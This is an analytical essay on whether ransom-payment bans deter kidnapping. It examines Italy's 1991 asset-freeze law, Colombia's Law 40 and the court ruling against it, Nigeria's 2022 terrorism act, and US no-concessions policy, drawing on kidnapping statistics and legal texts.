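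The freeze came too late to stop the first payment of a billion lire. It may have helped to stop a second, but the gang still held Casella for almost a year and a half after the first. A hostage costs little to feed, and a kidnapper who believes that the family is rich can wait for the state to relent. Strangio came to the handover because he expected money, which supports Fumagalli Carulli's point about negotiation. How Casella got free remains uncertain. Because self-described mediators turned up in the case, Barbieri and Mete suspect that the Interior Ministry had its own plan, but they found no firm proof.

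Families in Casella's position often felt that the magistrate had betrayed them, and they looked for others to pay or mediate for them. In some cases, according to Barbieri and Mete, a fairly stable network of state agents, intermediaries and gang members arranged releases for money. Freezing a family's bank account did not affect payments from secret government funds.

### Who paid after 1991

Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that people kept paying ransoms after the law. They report more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, possibly because journalists had become better at finding out about secret state funds. The Antimafia Commission disagreed about the state's role. It concluded that only the victims' relatives had paid in the early 1990s, so some relatives were still paying despite the freeze.

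The best-documented case of the state using its own exception is the kidnapping of Giuseppe Soffiantini, a businessman taken from his home near Brescia in June 1997. His captors demanded 20 billion lire and mutilated him twice. He told the Commission that they became vicious whenever they expected money and police arrived instead. In 1998, the year of his release, the Brescia prosecutor asked a judge to authorise money for a controlled ransom payment, according to a court document cited in Mazzenzana.

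That September, a deputy in Italy's lower house of parliament described the outcomes of the Soffiantini case and two others as shameful secret deals that the government had presented as successes. He complained that the state was punishing people who broke the freeze while bargaining with criminals itself. His accusation proves nothing about the other two cases, but it suggests how the policy looked from outside by then. A kidnapper reading the newspapers could also have concluded that the state was willing to bargain.

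Calabria had six more kidnappings between 1992 and 1993. The victims were not rich, and the kidnappers were not members of the 'Ndrangheta. Roberto Pennisi, an anti-mafia prosecutor in Reggio Calabria, told the Commission that the kidnappers believed someone else might pay if the family did not, because the press had widely reported that parts of the state had paid ransoms in earlier cases. The Commission thought it reasonable to suppose that the kidnappings stopped when this belief turned out to be wrong.

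This is the best evidence in the Italian record that refusing to pay can deter kidnappers, because it concerns what kidnappers believed and not just how many people they took. But it is one prosecutor's reading of six cases, and it is mainly about whether the state would pay. It also shows that freezing a family's assets makes the family a poor target only if the kidnapper is sure that no one else will pay.

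### Most of the fall came before the law

The overall figures weaken the case that Law 82 ended the kidnappings. Barbieri and Mete count 511 kidnappings between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 between 1985 and 1994, about ten a year. After that there were very few. The Interior Ministry's yearly figures, published by the Antimafia Commission, show the timing more precisely. They count people instead of incidents, so the totals differ slightly.

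| Years | People kidnapped for ransom | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | 334 | 56 |
| 1980–83 | 177 | 44 |
| 1984 | 19 | 19 |
| 1985–90 | 72 | 12 |
| 1991 (the year of the law) | 12 | 12 |
| 1992–97 | 28 | 5 |

The average number of kidnappings per year fell by about 40 between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, but it had already fallen by about 32 before the law existed. Parliament acted when kidnapping had already become fairly rare, which makes the law's effect hard to judge. The usual worry about laws passed just after a peak hardly applies, since the worst year was 1977, when kidnappers took 75 people.

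The later fall, from 12 kidnappings a year to fewer than five, was still a drop of about 60%, and the law could in principle explain some of it. But the drop was not immediate. Kidnappers took 17 people in the two years before 1991 and 16 in the two years after it, and the numbers became low only from 1994. Eight months after the law took effect, kidnappers seized Roberta Ghidini near Brescia. She was freed a month later in Calabria.

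The official count also seems to omit some kidnappings. Magistrates in Milan told the Commission about 24 kidnappings within the city's Chinese community between 1993 and 1997, including 12 in 1994 and six in 1997. The national totals for those two years are five and four, so they can't include all of these cases. If the official figures include none of the 24, adding them raises the average for 1992–97 from about five a year to nearly nine and removes much of the fall after the law. The magistrates suspected a Chinese criminal group of trying to establish itself in Milan, so these kidnappings may have had little to do with the freeze.

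Magistrates were already freezing assets before the 1991 law, so freezes might have contributed to the earlier fall in kidnappings. If so, comparing the years before and after the law understates the effect of freezing. Testing this would require a count of freezes by year and region, to see whether kidnapping fell fastest where magistrates froze assets most often.

### What else could have ended the kidnappings

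Policing fits the timing of the early fall in kidnappings well. Between 1975 and 1983, bands of travelling fairground workers carried out many kidnappings in northern Italy. The police caught the main organisers and the courts convicted them, which the Commission believed ended the bands' kidnappings. Inside the 'Ndrangheta, kidnapping became the business of a few families during the 1980s. Barbieri and Mete point out that these families became more professional and earned more, but that their small number made them easier to pursue. By then, investigators had studied hundreds of cases and had better techniques for identifying kidnappers when they made contact. A 1987 decree, which the government sent to parliament for approval, allowed judges to delegate searches of bank accounts to the police in kidnapping cases. In the early 1990s, new anti-mafia prosecutors in Milan and Turin broke up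 the Calabrian groups there and put thousands of people on trial.

Kidnapping also became more dangerous for the kidnappers. In January 1990, after an informer told them about a planned kidnapping near Luino, on Lake Maggiore, the Carabinieri killed all four men who came to carry it out. Parliament also changed the prison rules so that convicted kidnappers who refused to cooperate with the authorities could no longer earn privileges available to other prisoners. The chance of capture and the punishment were both rising, whatever happened to the chance of payment.

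**The drug trade** gave the gangs a more profitable alternative to kidnapping. Pennisi believed that the 'Ndrangheta gave up kidnapping in 1991 because it had gained control of the international cocaine trade, where a month's income far exceeded what kidnapping brought in. Drug dealing also depended on avoiding police attention, and every kidnapping filled the Aspromonte with police. In the same year, the Calabrian clans ended a war that had begun in 1985 and set up a joint leadership that wanted as little attention as possible. The Sicilian mafia had given up kidnapping for similar reasons much earlier, without any law on victims' assets. Its leaders banned kidnapping within Sicily in the 1970s because it lost them public sympathy and attracted police, and its members soon stopped kidnapping elsewhere and put their money into drugs.

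The drug explanation works less well for Sardinia. A parliamentary inquiry in 1972 found that the island's bandits kept their ransoms there and did not invest them in drugs or arms. Yet kidnapping fell in Sardinia too, from about 47 cases in the 1970s to 38 in the 1980s and 16 in the 1990s, according to data from Detotto and colleagues that exclude victims who died. Something other than cocaine probably contributed to that fall, and the freeze is one candidate. Detotto and colleagues mention better enforcement and perhaps economic growth.

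Barbieri and Mete put most weight on politics, especially electoral pressure. In the 1970s, terrorism and mafia killings were so common that kidnappings did not stand out. By the late 1980s, political violence had declined and private television channels were competing for emotional stories. About ten thousand people marched in Turin for the release of a kidnapped boy, Marco Fiora. During the Casella case, 42 Calabrian mayors resigned in protest at the government's failure to defeat the mafia. The Christian Democrats, who had led Italy's governments for decades, were losing ground to new parties and needed to look effective. Their general secretary called for the death penalty for kidnappers who killed.

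This explains why the state became much tougher around 1990, but, like the law, it can't explain the collapse in kidnappings in 1984 and 1985. Barbieri and Mete themselves say that public attention grew after kidnapping had passed its peak. In explaining how the last kidnappers came to stop, they see Law 82 as one part of a show of force that also included soldiers in the Aspromonte and longer prison stays, while officials privately kept in touch with the gangs.

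Several authors give more credit to restrictions on paying. According to Detotto and colleagues, Richard Wright, who has written about ransom negotiations from experience, attributes a large reduction in Italian kidnapping to policy reforms. The encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping* (Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon, 2019) states that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though it may affect deaths and the length of captivity. That is what theory predicts, but in their study of Sardinia the same three economists acknowledge that they cannot tell how any of their variables affects the decision to kidnap. The Antimafia Commission said only that there was possibly some connection between the law and the 'Ndrangheta's withdrawal in the same year.

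One bill in the Senate would have made the freeze discretionary again. Senator Martelli (1997), in *Abrogazione dell'articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8*, proposed repealing it, arguing that it had done nothing to solve the problem. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because kidnappings had fallen to a handful a year and nobody could know how many there would have been without the freeze. On balance, policing and the drug trade explain the large fall of the 1980s better than any restriction on payment does. The freeze may have helped end a crime that was already in decline, but its effect was probably small, because relatives could still pay without punishment and evidently did.

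### Did the freeze shorten captivity?

A freeze might also change what happens to victims after they are kidnapped. Detotto and colleagues studied the length of captivity in 134 Sardinian kidnappings between 1960 and 2010. Captivity lasted 57 days on average and 325 at most, and someone paid a ransom in three-quarters of the cases.

They begin with a model in which the family can offer a little more each day as it sells property and borrows from friends. The kidnapper compares the extra money he would get by waiting another day with the risk that the hostage will die or escape or that the police will come. Suppose the family can offer 100 on the first day and 5 more each day after. Holding the hostage costs the kidnapper 1 a day, and each day there is a 2% chance that he loses everything. Leaving punishment aside, he does best to wait until the offer reaches 195, which takes 19 days.

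A freeze can shorten or lengthen the kidnapper's wait. If it slows the family's fundraising from 5 a day to 3, waiting is no longer worth the risk, and he takes the 100 at once. But if it cuts the first offer from 100 to 40 and the family can still raise 5 a day from friends, he waits 31 days. The economists expected the first effect to be stronger, because a family can pay quickly before the authorities find out, and help from friends eventually runs out.

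To test this, they estimated hazard ratios. Here, a hazard ratio is the chance that an ongoing captivity ends on a given day when some factor is present, divided by the chance when it is absent. A ratio above 1 means that captivities with that factor tend to end sooner. For example, if an ongoing captivity has a 2% chance of ending each day, it lasts 50 days on average. A ratio of 3 would raise the daily chance to 6% and cut the average to about 17 days.

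The first estimate put the daily chance of release under the compulsory freeze at 1.11 times the chance without it, which is very close to no effect. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.4, so the freeze could have halved the chance or more than doubled it. Adjusting for the lengthening of captivities over the decades raised the ratio to 3.07, with a margin of roughly 1.2 to 8. This result is statistically significant and suggests that the freeze made captivities much shorter.

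The second estimate, however, assumes that without the law, captivities would have kept lengthening at the same pace after 1991. If they would have stopped lengthening anyway, the method wrongly attributes the difference to the law. When the economists accounted for time by treating each decade separately instead, the effect was again insignificant. Barbieri and Mete found that the average captivity across Italy rose from 49 days in the 1970s to 99 in the 1980s, then fell to 74 in the 1990s. The fall could reflect the freeze, better police work or the departure of the gangs that held hostages longest.

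The sample is also very small, since only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings (13%) happened after the compulsory freeze came in. In some of these, captivity was very long, about 200 days on average. Giuseppe Vinci, for instance, spent ten months in a plywood cell one and a half metres by two, with only candles for light. The others were express kidnappings, which Detotto and colleagues define as lasting up to four days. In a typical one, the kidnappers march the victim to a cash machine.

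They think the freeze caused this split because some kidnappers settled for whatever they could get before a judge acted, while others waited much longer as the family struggled to find money. This explanation is plausible and matches Wright's observation that express kidnappings were becoming more common. But if the freeze shortened some captivities and lengthened others, a single ratio of 3.07 describes neither group well.

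Their direct test of the idea does not support it. They used a probit model, which estimates how a factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether the law made a kidnapping more likely to be express. The estimated effect was 6.54 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is effectively zero. They describe it as small but statistically significant. However, its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is about 70 times as large as the effect, and an estimate normally has to be at least about twice its standard error to count as significant.

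The significance markers may belong to another number from the same calculation. The model probably also had too many explanatory variables for the roughly 27 express kidnappings in the data. It predicts almost perfectly which kidnappings were express, and probit estimates are often meaningless when that happens. Whatever the cause, the result can't show that the freeze encouraged express kidnapping. The evidence for the split is the pattern of those 17 captivities.

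The study also covers only reported kidnappings, and a family that pays within a day to avoid a freeze may never tell the police. If the law did encourage quick payments, the data would miss some of the best evidence of it. The economists left out the 28 hostages who died, because they could not tell when those captivities ended. The results would therefore omit any hostage killed because the freeze kept the family from paying. So even if captivities did become shorter, the study cannot show that hostages were safer.

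### Heavier penalties and hostages' deaths

The other way to deter kidnapping is to punish it more severely, but this can endanger hostages. It can weaken marginal deterrence, the extra punishment that gives a criminal a reason not to commit a worse crime. If kidnapping carries nearly the same sentence as murder, a kidnapper has less to lose by killing a hostage who could identify him.

Suppose a kidnapper has a 30% chance of conviction if he releases the hostage and a 20% chance if he kills the only witness. If kidnapping carries ten years in prison and murder 30, his expected sentence is three years if he releases the hostage and six if he kills. If the sentence for kidnapping rises to 25 years, his expected sentence after a release rises to seven and a half years, while the figure for murder stays at six. The state would then have to raise the sentence for murder above 37.5 years to make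 release the better choice again. The example depends on release making conviction more likely. Iqbal and colleagues showed that in this case even Selten's calm kidnapper may kill.

Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, looked for this effect in Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. They found that a larger share of hostages died after Italy raised the penalties for kidnapping, and that the share fell when it later raised the penalties for murder. The fall makes the finding more convincing, because a general rise in violence would be unlikely to end just when the penalty for murder went up. But there were few deaths and few changes in the law to compare. Barbieri and Mete saw no marked change in the yearly death rate from 1972 to 1995, apart from a brief spike in 1989.

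Fumagalli Carulli's 1996 bill left the sentences unchanged, at 25 to 30 years for kidnapping and life for killing the hostage. She warned that a longer sentence for kidnapping would practically equate the two crimes and put victims' lives at risk. Soffiantini's captors seem to have reasoned similarly. They told him that he would be the first to die if the police came, and that they would fight to the end because surrender meant 30 years in prison.

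## Ransom bans in Colombia and Nigeria

Less than two years after Italy made its asset freeze compulsory, Colombia adopted a law that restricted families even more. Ten months later, the Constitutional Court struck down most of the rules that bound families. In Nigeria, the press reported in 2022 that the Senate had made it illegal to pay a ransom, but the law that took effect two weeks later does not clearly forbid it. Neither country has tested a ransom ban for long, but Colombia provides evidence on whether a ban can survive in court and what happens when kidnappers want more than a ransom.

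### What Colombia's Law 40 forbade

More than a million Colombians signed a petition for a law against kidnapping, and on 19 January 1993 Congress adopted *Ley 40 de 1993*, or Law 40. The law punished most of the steps a family would have to take to pay a ransom, though no article says outright that paying is a crime. Anyone who negotiated a ransom or acted as a go-between faced one to two years in prison. Anyone who knowingly joined in a transaction to raise ransom money faced one to five years. People who knew directly of a kidnapping and did not report it faced six months to a year. Law 40 made no exception for close relatives, whom Italy exempted from its similar rule.

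The law also restricted ransom money from outside the family. Ransom insurance was void, and insurers and brokers who sold it faced fines. Banks could not lend money for a ransom or guarantee a loan for one. The government could cancel a company's public contracts if its manager helped pay for an employee's release, and had to expel a foreign subcontractor that did the same. Contractors who gave in to ordinary extortion risked the same penalties. A public official who helped with a payment lost his post and could not hold another for ten years.

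As soon as prosecutors had reliable news of a kidnapping, they had to list the property of the victim, the victim's spouse or partner, and relatives as distant as uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces. The relatives had to declare under oath what they and the victim owned. They could still live in their houses and run their businesses, but they needed permission to sell or mortgage anything outside the ordinary course of business. Banks had to report unusual withdrawals and wait up to ten days for a prosecutor's approval. If they had good reason, prosecutors could also supervise the property of friends and of companies in which the relatives were partners. These controls covered more people than Italy's compulsory freeze, which applied only to the victim's household.

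Law 40 did let prosecutors suspend the supervision to help track the kidnappers, and a family that reported the crime and worked with prosecutors could agree on other arrangements. Like Senator Fumagalli Carulli's later proposal in Italy, this gave families a reason to go to the authorities if they trusted the prosecutor more than they feared the kidnappers.

The sentences for kidnapping were so long that they left little extra punishment to deter kidnappers from killing a hostage. Kidnapping for ransom carried 25 to 40 years in prison, the same range as murder, and another 8 to 20 years if the gang held the victim for more than 15 days or obtained the ransom. Killing someone to conceal another crime carried 40 to 60 years, and no sentence could exceed 60. Kidnappers who had held a hostage for months and collected the money therefore already risked 60 years, the most they could get for killing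 him. Congress did give kidnappers a reason to stop early, since in most cases a court could cut their sentence by up to half if they released the hostage within 15 days without getting what they wanted.

### Why the Constitutional Court objected

A citizen, Alberto Zuleta Londoño, challenged nine articles of the law. Colombia's Constitutional Court decided the case on 24 November 1993, in *Sentencia No. C-542/93*. The judges held that the state could not require people to sacrifice life or freedom for the general interest unless they freely agreed. They relied on Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a human being merely as a means to an end. In their view, the general interest could override lesser rights, such as property, but not the rights to life and liberty.

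Much of the legal argument concerned necessity, a defence in Colombia's criminal code. It justifies an otherwise criminal act committed to protect one's own or another person's right from a present or imminent danger. The person must have no other way to avoid the danger, must not have caused it deliberately or through carelessness, and must have no legal duty to face it. The Court found that hostages' families generally met all these conditions. The hostage was in danger of death, the authorities usually failed to free hostages, the family had not brought the kidnapping on itself, and civilians, unlike soldiers, have no legal duty to face danger.

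The judges said that Congress could not withdraw the defence, even though it had written the criminal code, because the defence rests on the constitution. Under the constitution, the authorities exist to protect people's lives, property and freedoms. The judges reasoned that when the authorities fail to protect a hostage, for whatever reason, they cannot punish the relatives who step in. They added that the constitution requires citizens to respond humanely when someone's life is in danger, so a person who pays to save a hostage is carrying out a duty.

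The judges also rejected a milder ban that would make ransom payments unlawful but not criminal. They reasoned that a person who pays under threat does not truly consent, so the law cannot treat the payment as an illegal bargain made by choice, and the payer can sue to get the money back. They called such a ban absurd and compared it to forbidding people to die or fall ill. The comparison goes too far, because some families do refuse to pay or offer less than the kidnappers ask. A threat makes the choice unfair but does not remove it, and a ban could deter kidnappers if it changed what enough families chose.

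The Court addressed deterrence, calling it a half-truth that paying a ransom harms society by strengthening criminals. It reasoned that the hostage is in danger now, while the danger to other people is only potential and becomes real only if the authorities fail to stop the next kidnapping. But in a country with more than a thousand kidnappings a year, somebody was certain to be kidnapped next, even if nobody could say who. The Court's answer works better as a principle than as a prediction. If the state may never sacrifice an unwilling hostage to protect others, banning families from paying ransoms would be unconstitutional even if researchers proved that the ban prevented hundreds of kidnappings.

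Vladimiro Naranjo Mesa, the judge whose draft the majority had rejected, dissented in part. He would have kept the supervision of property and the rules for banks. He relied on a traditional ethical principle that a person may sometimes accept harm as a side effect of a good act, but may not do harm to bring about good. He argued that a family that refuses to pay aims to defend everyone's safety and only accepts the risk to the hostage, while a family that pays gives the kidnappers exactly what they wanted and merely hopes for the hostage's return. But the same principle can also justify paying, since relatives who pay aim to rescue the hostage and would gladly avoid enriching the kidnappers.

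Naranjo also cited a report by the foundation País Libre that about 60% of hostages whose ransoms were paid did not come back alive, which would make paying a poor way to save them. But Gilbert (2018), in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive*, puts survival among Colombia's 40,000 hostages at more than 90%. Both figures could be true of the same hostages only if ransoms were paid for fewer than one in six, because otherwise deaths in that group alone would make up at least 10% of all hostages. Gilbert's figure covers a much longer period, so it does not strictly refute the claim about the early 1990s. A presidential adviser who defended the law before the Court cited the same 60% to support a weaker claim, that paying did not guarantee a hostage's life or physical safety. Naranjo's version may be a misreading of that statistic.

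### What fell and what survived

People sometimes describe the judgment as the end of Colombia's ransom ban, but the Court left parts of it in place.

| Rule in Law 40 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Supervision of relatives' property (article 18) | Struck down |
| No legal claims for people who handed over ransom money (article 19) | Struck down |
| Limits on withdrawals, and banks' duty to report them (articles 20 and 21) | Struck down |
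| Ban on loans and guarantees for ransoms (article 24) | Struck down |
| Prison for negotiating or insuring a ransom (article 12) | Survived, except where a defence such as necessity applies |
| Dismissal of officials who help to pay (article 16) | Survived, with the same exception |
| Penalties for companies that pay (article 25) | Survived, with the same exception |
| Ransom insurance void, and fines for those who sell it (article 26) | Survived almost whole |

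The Court upheld the insurance rule because insurers act for profit and cannot plead necessity. Relatives, friends and employers could no longer be imprisoned for paying to save a life, though a go-between who took part only to make money, or who wanted to enrich the kidnappers, still could be. The judges also found that the supervision of property invaded privacy and treated relatives as suspects before they had done anything.

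Zuleta had not challenged the crime of knowingly joining in a transaction to fund a ransom, but the Court struck it down in another judgment in 1994, according to notes in an official edition of Law 40. The Court upheld the duty to report a kidnapping. After that, Colombia had bans on ransom insurance and on profiting from ransoms, but hardly any restrictions on families.

### Did kidnapping fall while the ban lasted?

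Supporters of Law 40 told the Court that the law was already working. The Defence Ministry's figures, which Naranjo quoted in his dissent, appear to support them. The ministry counted 273 fewer kidnappings in the first five months of 1993 than in the same months of 1992, a fall of 32%. But the count for the months between those two periods, calculated by subtraction from the ministry's other totals, looks different.

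| Period | Kidnappings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 259 | 22 |
| 1988 | 709 | 59 |
| 1991 | 1,717 | 143 |
| 1992 | 1,320 | 110 |
| January–May 1992 | 852 | 170 |
| June–September 1992 | 224 | 56 |
| October–December 1992 | 244 | 81 |
| January–May 1993 (Law 40 in force from 20 January) | 579 | 116 |

The large fall in kidnappings came in the middle of 1992, well before the law. After the law took effect, kidnappings rose by about 40% compared with the three months before. The ministry wrote at one point that the 1993 figures ran to June instead of May. If so, kidnappings averaged about 97 a month, still more than at the end of 1992.

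This does not mean that the law caused more kidnapping, because the new duty to report may have brought to light cases that families would once have kept quiet. The count for late 1992 may also be incomplete, since a fall from 170 a month to 56 is suspiciously steep. The ministry dated the decline from October 1992, when the law was in preparation, yet its own totals imply fewer kidnappings per month between June and September. It credited the security forces, a publicity campaign and help from citizens as well as Law 40.

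The acting Procurador General, Colombia's chief public watchdog, told the Court that kidnappings had only appeared to fall since the law was passed. He thought the law frightened families more than kidnappers, and that more families were now hiding kidnappings from the authorities. He attributed any real improvement to the armed forces, especially the special anti-kidnapping units known as UNASE groups. He gave no count of hidden cases, which would be hard to produce. But his concern was reasonable, because a family that reported a kidnapping could lose control of its savings the same day.

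The ban doesn't show whether outlawing ransom payments deters kidnapping. It applied to families for ten months, and there are no figures on how many paid during that time. Kidnappers also had little reason to believe it would last, since the challenge was before the Court by mid-1993. A gang planning to hold a hostage for a year could wait for the ruling.

Colombia's worst years came later. Anja Shortland, an economist who studies the trade in hostages, calls 1993 to 2010 the country's great kidnapping boom. Shortland's *A Protection Model of Kidnapping* analyses more than 35,000 cases from those 18 years, an average of more than 1,900 a year, above even the ministry's total for 1991. Kidnapping peaked around 2000 and then declined. Families were free to pay ransoms during nearly all of the boom, so it does not show that kidnapping soared despite a ban. Blaming the Court would be just as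 hasty without evidence that families paid more often after November 1993 than before, and that the armed groups would otherwise have stayed as they were.

### Kidnapping as a way of collecting "taxes"

For the guerrillas, a ransom was often only part of what a kidnapping earned. In *The Logic of Kidnapping in Civil War* (2022), the political scientist Danielle Gilbert argues that kidnapping helped Colombia's rebel groups collect protection money, their main source of income. The groups called this money a tax on people in the areas where they operated, and they kidnapped those who would not pay. The ransom brought in much more than the victim had owed, and the kidnapping warned everyone else to keep paying.

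Gilbert made three trips to Colombia between 2017 and 2019. Her dissertation, *The Logic of Coercive Kidnapping*, draws on 78 interviews with former members of three guerrilla groups (the FARC, the ELN and the M-19), commanders of anti-kidnapping units and hostage negotiators. She also compiled data on 1,882 armed groups around the world and found that those that taxed local people were more likely to kidnap. Groups with a secure income from elsewhere, such as natural resources or a foreign government, were less likely to.

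A ransom ban may not deter a kidnapper who also profits from extortion. In the earlier example, the kidnapper had costs of 10 and an expected punishment worth 40. When his chance of collecting a ransom of 100 fell to 0.4, he expected to lose 10 and gave up. Now suppose that each kidnapping also frightens 20 landowners into paying him 3 each in "tax". That adds 60, so he expects to gain 50. Even if no family ever paid a ransom, he would still expect to gain 10, as long as the landowners stayed afraid.

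A ban could even make matters worse for some people. If landowners obeyed a law against paying extortion, guerrillas would see more of them as tax evaders and might kidnap them. And if ransoms became impossible to collect, kidnapping would lose its advantage over easier punishments, such as burning a farm or killing its owner. Law 40 penalized only contractors for extortion payments, so it barely tested either possibility. Both are still reasons to count murders and arson as well as kidnappings before calling such a ban a success.

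Gilbert's worldwide data show only a correlation between taxing and kidnapping, and a group strong enough to tax a region may be better at kidnapping for other reasons. The former guerrillas she interviewed may also prefer to remember kidnapping as a way to enforce rules rather than to get rich. However, she interviewed their opponents too, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Kidnapping in Colombia* independently reports that guerrillas usually dealt with rich farmers through extortion. It also reports that kidnapping became indiscriminate around the mid-1990s, when the urban middle class came under threat. Many of these new victims had probably never refused a tax, so ransom is a more likely motive for their kidnappings.

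### Why kidnapping later declined

Kidnapping in Colombia declined after 2000, even though families could legally pay ransoms throughout. A ban on family payments therefore cannot explain the decline, just as it cannot explain Brazil's in the 1970s. The ban on ransom insurance does not explain it either, because it was also in force while kidnapping was rising.

The specialised police and military units are a more likely cause. Gilbert found that frequent kidnapping needs an organisation, with separate people to seize the hostages, guard them and negotiate, and some protection against the police. Detectives who arrest a gang's negotiator or find its hiding places can stop a whole series of kidnappings. But the UNASE groups had existed since at least the early 1990s, and the worst years came after that. Special units were not enough while the guerrillas were strong in the countryside and could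 move hostages out of their reach.

The military campaign against the guerrillas addressed that problem. A group that loses territory has fewer places to hold hostages for months and fewer people to tax, so it has less ability and less reason to kidnap. But where the army weakens a group's hold without breaking it, more people may refuse to pay the tax, and the group may kidnap more of them to restore its authority. Military pressure could therefore have contributed first to the rise in kidnapping and then to the fall.

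Some of the decline in kidnapping could also reflect a change in how armed groups earned money, as in Calabria. The Guggenheim Foundation's study describes guerrillas as switching easily between drugs and kidnapping to pay for their operations, and drug traffickers as backing paramilitary groups partly to protect themselves from kidnappers. Separating these causes would require comparing districts to see whether kidnapping fell first where the army advanced, where the special units were most active, or where drug income grew, because the national totals fit all three explanations. Judging by the other South American cases, the campaign against the groups themselves deserves the most weight.

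### Nigeria's Senate bill and the law that replaced it

Nigerian families regularly paid ransoms long before their legislators considered a ban. In *The U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom*, an Obama-era comment, Campbell describes such payments as routine and notes that most victims are local people, even though foreign hostages get more attention.

In March 2021, Senator Ezenwa Onyewuchi introduced a short bill to outlaw ransom payments to abductors, kidnappers and terrorists. According to the Nigerian Senate's *Report of the Senate Committee on Judiciary, Human Rights & Legal Matters* (2022), ministries and anti-corruption agencies asked for much broader changes at a public hearing in February 2022. Nigeria was in danger of being placed on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The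 committee therefore replaced Onyewuchi's bill with a new one of 100 clauses, covering terrorism in general. The explanatory note to the original bill gave its purpose as banning ransoms, but the note to the replacement does not mention them.

The two versions of the bill kept the same number, and the committee's report still listed a ransom ban as the bill's objective. The committee's chairman, Opeyemi Bamidele, also described the bill to the Senate as a ransom ban on 27 April 2022. That day Nairametrics reported in *Senate outlaws payment of ransom to kidnappers in amended terrorism act* (2022) that paying kidnappers was now illegal. A Senate vote could not make it illegal, because a bill also needs the president's assent. The president assented on 12 May, and the *Terrorism (Prevention and Prohibition) Act, 2022* took effect the same day.

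The Nigerian Act punishes hostage-taking with life imprisonment, or death if somebody dies. That section applies to anyone who sets a condition for a hostage's release, but does not mention families who meet the condition. The section on financing terrorism does not mention ransoms, but it could apply to some of them. It is a crime to "willingly" provide money while knowing, or having reasonable grounds to believe, that it will finance a terrorist or terrorist group. The penalty is life imprisonment, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone spent the money on an attack.

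Whether a ransom counts would depend largely on the word "willingly". A mother who sends money to a jihadist group to save her son knows who will receive it, but she would say that she had no real choice. The Colombian judges accepted that argument, but a Nigerian court might not. Another part of the same section omits the word and sets a sentence of 20 years to life for anyone who knowingly becomes involved in an arrangement that makes money available to a banned organisation. A professional negotiator or a friend who carries the cash would find it harder to avoid liability under that wording, and perhaps the mother would too.

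In Nigeria, a company that finances terrorism faces closure and a fine of at least 200 million naira, and its senior officers face at least 20 years in prison. If courts treated ransom payments as terrorist financing, these penalties would probably matter more to an employer with lawyers than to a farmer selling his land to free his daughter.

The Act is also narrower than Onyewuchi's bill, which would have covered payments to any kidnapper. The committee's bill defined terrorism as violence meant to further a political, religious, racial or ethnic ideology, and a gang that kidnaps only for money does not obviously fit. Paying such a gang may not be a crime under the financing rules unless the authorities have banned it as a terrorist group. Families often cannot tell which kind of group is holding their relative, so they can't easily know whether the law applies.

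Bamidele has since sponsored another bill in the Nigerian Senate that would treat kidnapping as terrorism, even when the only motive is ransom. The bill would also cover people who finance or facilitate the planning of a kidnapping. It would not clearly cover relatives who pay a ransom, because they normally pay after the abduction. But if the law treated every kidnapper as a terrorist, the existing rules on terrorist financing could apply to far more ransoms than they do now.

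### Why nobody can measure the effect of Nigeria's law

Armed groups carried out mass abductions from Nigerian schools again in 2025, more than three years after the Act. Because it is unclear whether Nigeria has a ransom ban, neither supporters nor critics of refusal can cite this as evidence that a ban failed or was harmless. A study of "the ransom ban of 2022" would measure what people believed about the law from news reports at least as much as what it forbade.

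The belief that paying had become a crime could still have led some families to refuse, or to sell their property more quietly, and kidnappers to expect less. To detect this, researchers would need to know how often families paid before and after May 2022. Police records would miss families who kept quiet for fear of prosecution. Counts from news reports include the abduction of a hundred pupils but miss many of the farmers and travellers whom gangs take one at a time. A household survey can find those cases, but people may not admit that they paid, especially if they think it is illegal. These methods can give very different totals for the same year, so an apparent change may come from switching between them.

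Any effect on ransoms would also be hard to attribute to the ban, because the Act's other measures, such as life imprisonment for hostage-taking and new powers over terrorist money, took effect on the same day. The Act applied in every Nigerian state, so researchers have no unaffected region for comparison.

A law against families paying ransoms would do little to discourage kidnappers who expect the government to pay. Reports that officials have paid for the release of kidnapped schoolchildren are disputed, but kidnappers who believe them may seize a whole class expecting the state to pay, much as the last Calabrian kidnappers hoped it would.

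## American and British hostages since 2001

People who kidnap Americans or Britons have less reason than Nigerian gangs to hope that a government will pay, because the US and British governments have refused to make concessions since the 1970s. Many other Western governments reportedly pay, and their citizens also work as journalists, traders and aid workers in the same dangerous places. Researchers can therefore compare nationalities instead of the years before and after a law. If refusing concessions deters kidnappers, they should take fewer Americans and Britons than otherwise expected. American and British hostages should fare worse than others if the policy endangers them.

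### What each government forbids

President Barack Obama restated the American policy in June 2015, after the Islamic State had killed several American hostages in Syria. His directive, *U.S. Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (White House, 2015), rules out all concessions to hostage-takers. Officials may still talk to captors and help families do so. The accompanying executive order refers to the government's "no concessions policy" and was still printed in the U.S. Code in August 2026.

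American families can pay ransoms without much fear of prosecution. American law makes it a crime to give material support to a terrorist organisation, and Jenkins reports that at least two families of hostages in Syria were warned that negotiating a ransom could lead to charges. In its *FACT SHEET* (2015), the White House promised that the Justice Department would not add to families' pain by suggesting they could be prosecuted. Some newspapers took this as a change of policy, but according to Jenkins the government had never intended to prosecute relatives. The promise did not change the law, so a family that pays terrorists still depends on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

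The United States also lets other governments make concessions for American hostages. When terrorists forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon in 1985, they demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners held by Israel. Israel released some during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages were free, and said the first releases were unrelated to the hijacking. The United States could say it had conceded nothing except a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. Yet the 2015 directive also commits American officials to persuading other governments not to make concessions.

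Exchanges of prisoners of war are another exception. In 2014 the Obama administration gave up Taliban prisoners for Staff Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. Jenkins explains that the United States had not designated the Taliban a terrorist group, and that it has long exchanged prisoners with its enemies in wartime. Other armed groups may not distinguish such an exchange from a concession to hostage-takers.

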